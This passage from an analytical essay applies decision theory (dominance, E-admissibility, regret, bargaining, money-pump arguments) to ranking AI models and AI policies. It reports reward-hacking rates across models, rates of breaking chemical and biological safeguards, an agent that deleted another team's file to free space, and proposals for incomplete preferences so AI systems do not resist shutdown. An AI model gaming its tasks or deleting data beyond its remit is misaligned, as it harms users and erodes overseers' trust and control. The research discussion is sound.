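Tests can also miss failures that do occur. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its tool for finding cheating in records of AI evaluations may miss some cases. If a tool catches only half of all failures, finding none in n tests puts the failure rate below 6/n, not 3/n (own calculation).

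### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the measure has only two outcomes, it always gives a ranking or a tie, and Astra dominates every model with a higher rate.

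Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Chemical safeguards broken | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological safeguards broken | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in every row, so people can agree on it without agreeing on how much each hazard matters. Sampling error is a bigger worry for the two OpenAI models. Reliably distinguishing a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 1.1% would take about 13,000 independent runs of each model (own calculation).

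Astra could stop dominating Neon once the severity of cheats is considered. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Other cheats do little damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, classes 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe. If 3.4% of Neon's cheats were severe, about 0.27% of its runs would involve a severe cheat. Astra would have a higher chance of a severe cheat than that, and would no longer dominate, if more than 34% of its cheats were severe (own calculation). There is no evidence that the two models differ this much, but the cheating rate alone cannot rule it out.

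Taking usefulness into account could also undo the ranking. A model that refused every task would never cheat, so it would come first in a ranking based only on cheating. Suppose instead that people rank cheating below an honest failure and an honest failure below an honest success. If Neon honestly completed 75% of tasks and Astra 70% (invented figures), Neon would have the higher chance of the best outcome, but Astra would still have the lower chance of cheating, so neither would dominate. A hospital therefore can't choose a model from a safety ranking alone.

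### Whose scores, and which reference

All these methods depend on someone's judgment of what counts as harm. The harm score in Safe RLHF comes from people's comparisons of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Adding 50 points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the predicted preferences for that prompt (own calculation). These comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a bad answer about medicine is worse than a bad answer about weapons, but a distribution over all prompts requires that ranking. Matching the verdicts of different moral theories raised the same problem.

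The scale of the score also matters if the test requires a gap of 10 points, though it doesn't affect exact first-order dominance. A single score hides disagreement among the people who made the comparisons. Developers could instead learn a separate score for each group and require dominance on all the scores, or on enough of them to meet an approval threshold.

The ranking also depends on which measures are used and how they are weighted. Nitsure and colleagues let the user set the weights, so two users who weigh toxicity and accuracy differently can run the same test on the same responses and get different rankings. A unanimity rule, which ranks one system above another only if it does better under every weighting the users accept, would leave some pairs unranked.

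The choice of reference model may matter most. The scoring model judged 45% of the reference's responses unsafe in the 2026 experiments, so a new model could dominate the reference while giving unsafe responses 40% of the time (own calculation). Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Expectations* that if two models both dominate a fixed reference and have the same average reward, the usual methods cannot choose between them, even when one dominates the other. They instead search for a model that no other model dominates by more than a small margin. An undominated model always exists under mild conditions, but a model that dominates all the others may not.

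A developer will probably want to compare a new version with its current product, because the new version can plausibly improve on it at every level of harm. Someone who thinks the current product should never have been released could ask for a comparison with no release. If releasing nothing does no harm, a new model that sometimes does harm cannot dominate that option on harm.

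## What to do when no option dominates

A partial ordering can shorten a list of options even when it doesn't identify a best one. In the release example, the managers can drop immediate release, but they need something other than dominance to choose between staged release and withholding.

### Two rules for the options that remain

Maximality allows people to choose any undominated option. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is best under at least one view the group accepts. A view can be a forecast, a utility function or a way of weighting several considerations.

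Suppose two moral views score three AI policies on a common scale.

| Policy | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| A: full deployment | 10 | 0 |
| B: ban | 0 | 10 |
| C: limited deployment | 4 | 4 |

C does better than A on the second view and better than B on the first, so neither dominates it, and maximality keeps all three. If the first view has weight w and the second 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4. Whatever the weight, A or B scores at least 5, so C is never best and E-admissibility removes it (own calculation).

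Comparing the policies in pairs would not reveal this, because C beats A when w is below 0.4 and beats B when w is above 0.6. C fails only because A and B are both available. If a ban were impossible, C would be best whenever w was below 0.4. Whether an option is E-admissible therefore depends on which other options are available, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

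They give an example with the same structure, using forecasts instead of moral views. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The chance of the event is between 25% and 75%. Maximality allows all three bets, E-admissibility allows only the first two, and ranking options by their lowest expected value selects the third. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with others, including one that ranks options by their highest expected value.

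Unlike C, the partial cure that the doctor rightly prescribed in the earlier example survives E-admissibility, because it is best if the doctor weights the two possibilities equally. Limited deployment (C) would also survive if it scored 6 on both views, because it would then be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6 (own calculation). That result depends on counting the weightings between the two original views as acceptable views. A group that accepted only those two views would remove even this better version of C, which seems much too strict.

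*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2023) offers a compromise that lets people decide how far an option may depart from E-admissibility. In the original table, C comes closest to A and B at equal weights, where it trails both by one point (own calculation). A group might reasonably accept that shortfall if C had an advantage that the scores left out.

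### Tossing a coin between policies

An even lottery between A and B averages 5 on both views, so it beats C on both. Fishburn (1974), in *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets*, studied this kind of comparison. A set of options convexly dominates G if some lottery over them dominates G. For first-order dominance, this means there are probabilities λᵢ, adding up to 1, such that

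Σ λᵢFᵢ(x) ≤ G(x) for every level x, with a strict inequality for at least one.

The lottery's expected utility is an average of the options' expected utilities, so at least one option is as good as the lottery. Everyone who accepts the order of the outcomes can therefore find an option in the set at least as good as G, though that option may differ from person to person.

Suppose the managers in the release example add a limited release, with a 0.8% chance of disaster, 3% of serious harm, 60% of little change, 22% of moderate benefit and 14.2% of large benefit. Neither staged release nor withholding dominates it, but an even lottery between those two does. The lottery's cumulative chances at the first four levels are 0.75%, 3.5%, 62.5% and 85%, compared with 0.8%, 3.8%, 63.8% and 85.8% for limited release (own calculation). Cautious managers should prefer withholding to limited release, and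 bolder ones should prefer staged release. They can therefore all agree that limited release is not the best option, even if they disagree about which option is best.

When lotteries are among the available options, maximality and E-admissibility usually agree. Schervish and colleagues cite a proof of this by Peter Walley for sets of forecasts that include their boundaries, and give an example where the rules differ because part of the boundary is missing. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, every undominated choice is optimal in some situation. Their framework covers first- and second-order dominance.

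Whether a lottery is acceptable depends a good deal on whether people can repeat the choice. A company can send half its users to one AI model and half to another, and the overall results will be close to the average. A lottery between launching superintelligence and banning it forever would produce either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never the average of (5, 5), and the losing side would have to live with the result.

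If the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already include each side's attitude to risk, so both sides should value the lottery at 5. If the scores measure lives or income, people may prefer the certain 4 from C. For someone whose utility is the square root of the score, C is worth 2 and the lottery about 1.58 (own calculation).

Few people seem to enjoy randomising for its own sake. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reports an experiment in which less than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing two lotteries over choosing either. Expected utility theory rules out such a preference for any one person, so the case for tossing a coin has to come from fairness between people with different views. That case is weak for an irreversible AI policy, since most of those affected would not have agreed to the toss. If the toss led to a ban, the losers would also have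 every reason to reopen the decision, while a launch might be impossible to undo. If the parties would not honour the result, the lottery is not an available option and cannot be a reason to reject C.

### Excluding extreme utility functions

In 2002 Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed almost stochastic dominance, which allows a small violation of the usual test. F almost first-order dominates G if

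(area where F's cumulative line is above G's) / (total area between the lines) ≤ ε

for some chosen ε below 0.5. The rule gives the same ranking as unanimity among people whose utility functions are nowhere more than 1/ε − 1 times as steep as they are anywhere else.

Tarsney's comparison of a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 51% chance of saving ten shows why this is attractive. The first option's line is higher by 0.01 over the first ten lives, an area of 0.1, and lower by 0.5 over the next 990, an area of 495. The ratio is about 0.0002. To prefer the second option, someone would have to value each of the first ten lives more than 4,950 times as much as each later one (own calculation).

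Unlike exact first-order dominance, the method requires an agreed scale when applied to AI. Suppose the managers score the five outcomes in the release example at 0, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Comparing staged release with withholding then gives an area of 0.8 against staged release and 19 in its favour. The ratio is about 4%, so staged release wins unless someone's utility is more than about 24 times as steep at some points on the scale as at others. But if disaster means extinction and they score it at −10,000, the ratio rises to about 73%, and staged release fails for every permitted ε (own calculation). Choosing the scale and the tolerance can therefore amount to deciding in advance how much weight to give people who are especially worried about extinction.

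### Reporting where the answer changes

An adviser who cannot justify excluding anyone's values can still report the threshold at which the decision changes. In the release example, the managers only need to agree on whether the gap between disaster and serious harm is more or less than 184 times as large as the other gaps.

If C scored 6 in the policy example, the adviser could report that a ban is best when the first view's weight is below 0.4, limited deployment between 0.4 and 0.6, and full deployment above 0.6 (own calculation). Two people who give that view weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would then see that limited deployment is best under both weights.

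This method assumes that the other numbers are right. If staged release had a 1.5% chance of disaster instead of 1%, with the chance of serious harm lower by the same amount, the threshold would fall from 184 to 92 (own calculation). So it helps to report how the threshold changes with the forecast, especially for rare disasters. People may also adjust their stated values once they know which answer each value supports, so a committee might do better to ask for the values first.

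### Regret, voting and bargaining

Minimax regret compares each option with the best available option on each view and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. A and B each fall short by 10 on one view, while C falls short by 6 on both, so the rule selects C, which E-admissibility rules out. If an even lottery between A and B is available, the rule selects that instead, because its largest shortfall is 5 (own calculation).

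Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the result even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose two views score staged release at (6, 3) and a pause at (4, 4). Staged release has the smaller maximum regret, 1 compared with 2. If a permanent ban at (0, 9) is added, the maximum regret becomes 6 for staged release, 5 for the pause and 6 for the ban. The rule now chooses the pause, although neither view's scores for staged release or the pause have changed (own calculation). Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result by adding an option. The rule also requires both views to use a common scale. If the second view's scores were three times as large, the rule would choose the ban.

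Voting avoids the common scale because it uses only people's preferences among the options. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory votes in proportion to their credence in it. A theory with a credence of 1% then cannot overturn a clear majority, however high the stakes are under that theory. But voting can also leave out stakes that ought to matter. If limited deployment scored 9 on both views, a 60% majority for the first view would still choose full deployment, gaining one point on that view and losing nine on the other (own calculation).

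John Nash's bargaining solution takes account of the stakes without comparing the parties' units. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If limited deployment scored 9 on both views and failure to agree scored 0 on both, the parties would choose limited deployment, because its product is 81, compared with 25 for the even lottery. Tripling one party's scores would triple every product and leave the choice unchanged. Each theory's gain can also be raised to the power of its credence. If A and B were the only options, a theory with 1% credence would then get a 1% chance of its preferred policy (own calculation).

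The result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose developers would race ahead without an agreement, giving the first view 4 and the second view 0. The lottery that maximises the product would then give full deployment a 70% chance instead of 50% (own calculation). This may be a realistic prediction of how a negotiation would end, but it does not show that the developers' ability to race entitles them to more.

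### Keeping the status quo

Bewley's rule keeps the status quo unless a change is better under every accepted forecast. The rule can also require the change to be better under every accepted utility function. It always gives an answer when there is only one alternative to the status quo, but the answer can depend on which option people call the status quo.

The rule can lead to opposite choices from the same forecasts and values, depending on whether a system is already deployed. Suppose a company's managers give an AI system an 80% chance of success and value having no system at between 0.6 and 0.9, where catastrophe is 0 and success is 1. If they have not deployed the system, then under the rule they should not, because someone who values the status quo at 0.9 would object. If they have deployed it and could still withdraw it without further risk, they should keep it, because someone who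 values having no system at 0.6 would object to withdrawing it (own calculation).

Keeping the status quo unless another option dominates also gives companies a reason to act before anyone applies the rule. Supporters of a ban can describe the status quo as a world without superintelligence, and developers can describe it as continued research at today's speed. Under either description, the other side must prove that its policy is better on every view. A group that adopts the rule should therefore have a reason to protect the status quo other than its being listed first, perhaps that people have made plans around it or that leaving it is irreversible.

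### Waiting to learn

Waiting can help if the group disagrees about facts. Suppose full deployment is worth 10 if a safety method works and 0 if it does not, a ban is worth the reverse, and the two cases are equally likely. Acting now is worth 5 on average. Finding out first whether the method works is worth 10 minus the loss from waiting, so it is better if that loss is less than 5. If the research is right only 80% of the time, the loss must be less than 3 (own calculation).

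Research is less useful when people would still disagree after learning every fact. Koçak and colleagues traced relatively few of the disagreements about existential risk to values, which suggests that evidence could settle more than one would expect from how heated the arguments are. But waiting is also a policy with its own harms, including the deaths that Bostrom counts, so it needs the same scrutiny as the alternatives.

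A limited deployment can also be worth much more than its immediate score if it provides evidence and leaves both other policies open. Suppose limited deployment for the first tenth of a period would show whether the safety method works. The group would get a tenth of C's score (0.4) and then nine tenths of the best policy's score (9), for a total of 9.4 (own calculation). The earlier case against C assumed that the group would keep it permanently.

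### Meeting everyone's minimum

A group may also give up looking for the best option and ask only for one that everyone can accept. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find such an option by asking people yes-or-no questions. Each stakeholder i has a utility uᵢ for every option and a minimum τᵢ, both unknown to the organiser, and accepts a lottery that gives option j a probability xⱼ if

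Σ xⱼuᵢ(j) ≥ τᵢ

One of their examples has three stakeholders and three options. The last column shows what each stakeholder gets from a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

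Each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but all of them accept the lottery. Each stakeholder compares the lottery only with their own minimum, so nobody has to compare utilities between stakeholders.

To learn what one person will accept, the organiser first asks about each option alone. If the person accepts one and rejects another, the organiser asks about mixtures of the two, halving the range each time to find the point where the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 such points are enough to describe everything the person would accept. To save time, the organiser can find a lottery that satisfies everyone questioned so far, propose it to the others, and question in detail only someone who rejects it. The organiser then makes a new proposal and repeats the process.

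Choo and colleagues prove that this method either finds a lottery acceptable to everyone or shows that none exists. With n stakeholders, m options and answers precise to ε, it needs at most on the order of n² + nm × log(1/ε) questions. When there are many more stakeholders than options, a randomised version can avoid questioning most people in detail. Under any method, the number of questions must grow with the number of stakeholders, since any one of them might have a veto. When agreement is impossible, the demands of a group of at most m stakeholders are enough to prove it, so the organiser can see whose demands conflict.

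In the policy example, if each side insists on at least 4, both C and the even lottery are acceptable. If each side insists on at least 4.5, only near-even lotteries between A and B remain, not counting mixtures that include C. If each side insists on at least 6, no option is acceptable (own calculation).

The guarantees assume that people answer consistently and honestly and judge lotteries by expected utility. Honesty may be the hardest of these to secure, because people could gain by overstating their minimums. If each side's true minimum is 3, any lottery that gives the ban a 30% to 70% chance is acceptable. By claiming a minimum of 6, the ban's supporters could rule out any chance below 60% (own calculation). Choo and colleagues leave this incentive out of their analysis. They also show that when no lottery satisfies everyone, finding the one that satisfies the most people is computationally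 hard, even if the organiser knows all the utilities and minimums.

The paper's example of a lottery is a company sending 90% of its traffic to a high-performing but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Meeting a minimum on average makes sense there. But with a single irreversible launch, a stakeholder could accept the lottery in advance and still end up far below their minimum.

### Leaving the decision to a person

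The user of an AI system that helps people will sometimes be unable to rank the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the system should be able to recognise this. In their argument, the incomplete preferences are the user's, and the system aims to satisfy them. The system can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the user decide.

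Developers who collect people's comparisons for training usually do not let them reply that two answers are incomparable. Someone who cares about both views in the policy example, but has no settled weights, may pick A one day and B the next if they have to choose. A system that assumes they have a single utility function will treat the changes as mistakes. If it is also certain what that function is, it has no reason to let an apparently unreliable person decide. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a system that used a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred to them.

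Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people can report that options are incomparable and are otherwise rational, deferring to them is never dominated. Acting might also be undominated, so this doesn't prove that deferring is best. If people make mistakes, a system with no uncertainty about their preferences should not defer, and one with some uncertainty should defer only in certain cases.

When a system defers to a person, that person may still be unable to rank the options. In the model, the person keeps the existing option unless the proposal is better, so deferral gives the same result as the status-quo rule. Even so, a user who is told that two treatments are incomparable at least knows there is a decision to make. If the system picks one without telling the user that they are incomparable, the user may mistake its arbitrary choice for medical advice.

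### Whether incomplete preferences invite exploitation

Some theorists think leaving options unranked is irrational because it allows people to lose something for nothing. Suppose a ministry prefers a pause in AI development with £10 million for safety research to the same pause with £9 million, but has no preference between a supervised launch and either pause.

The ministry starts with the £10 million pause. Someone offers to swap it for the launch, and the ministry agrees because it does not consider the launch worse. For the same reason, it then agrees to swap the launch for the £9 million pause. It has now given up £1 million and gained nothing, although neither swap went against its preferences. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

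Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the ministry can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the £10 million pause, it should refuse the £9 million one and keep the launch. This rule never requires the ministry to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. With that knowledge, it would give up the £10 million pause only if some later option was not worse than that pause. That option can't be worse than the £9 million pause either, because it would then also be worse than the £10 million one.

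In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) objects that a past choice should not affect a later one. By the second offer, the £10 million pause is no longer available, so only the options still open should matter, and neither of them is better than the other. Gustafsson thinks the ministry's mistake was to accept the first offer, since doing so could leave it worse off but not better off.

This precaution would prevent the simple pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits the precaution. The ministry starts with the £10 million pause and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

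| Offer | What would replace the £10 million pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pause with £9 million |
| 2 | Pause with £8 million |
| 3 | Supervised launch |
| 4 | Supervised launch on slightly worse terms |

Suppose the ministry cannot rank either version of the launch against any of the pauses. At the fourth offer, it might accept the worse launch or keep its pause. At the third offer, it should accept the better launch, because refusing might lead to the worse one and could not lead to anything it prefers to the better one. At the second offer, it might accept the £8 million pause or wait for the better launch. At the first offer, it should accept the £9 million pause, because refusing might leave it with the £8 million pause and could not lead to anything it prefers to the £9 million one. The ministry therefore pays £1 million to keep a pause it already had.

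Thornley's policy also avoids this pump. After refusing £9 million, the ministry would not accept £8 million, and after refusing the better launch, it would not accept the worse one, so it can safely refuse the first offer. The status-quo rule protects it too, since none of the four offers is better than what it has (own calculation). The dispute is therefore about whether remembering past choices is irrational. In ordinary examples of the sunk-cost fallacy, people choose a worse option because of what they have already spent. The ministry uses its records only to choose between options it cannot rank, which seems much easier to defend.

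Thornley and Gustafsson also ask different questions, with Gustafsson asking what rationality requires while Thornley tries to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports this proposal with a choice rule. The system compares whole plans and picks, from those acceptable at the time, one that no other such plan previously dominated. Petersen proves that systems with suitably consistent preferences can avoid dominated plans this way, even when uncertain what will happen.

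John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. They also suggested that such preferences would tend to become complete, because the different sides of an agent could gain by making commitments to each other. Suppose a government cares about prosperity and liberty and will receive one of two equally likely proposals. The first would add 10 points for prosperity and subtract 1 for liberty, and the second would do the reverse. If the government accepts only changes that improve both, it will refuse either proposal and gain nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever one arrives, it gains an average of 4.5 points on each value (own calculation). From then on, it behaves much like a government that gives the two values equal weight.

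Petersen's rule would avoid refusing both proposals, because that plan is dominated. But a system following the rule might gradually lose the incomplete preferences that Thornley wants it to have. Petersen compares such a system to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will choose, but it could equally well have chosen the water. Petersen also proves limits on how closely the system's behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences in some cases where new options arrive unexpectedly. But a commenter on Petersen's post thought the rule merely made the whole change happen at the beginning.

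This is less of a risk for a committee than for the designer of a shutdown system, because a committee may welcome a compromise that settles later votes. Members who would each veto one of two AI bills can agree to pass both if each side gains more from one bill than it loses from the other. But they have to make the agreement binding, because once the first bill has passed, the side that wanted it has no reason to vote for the second.
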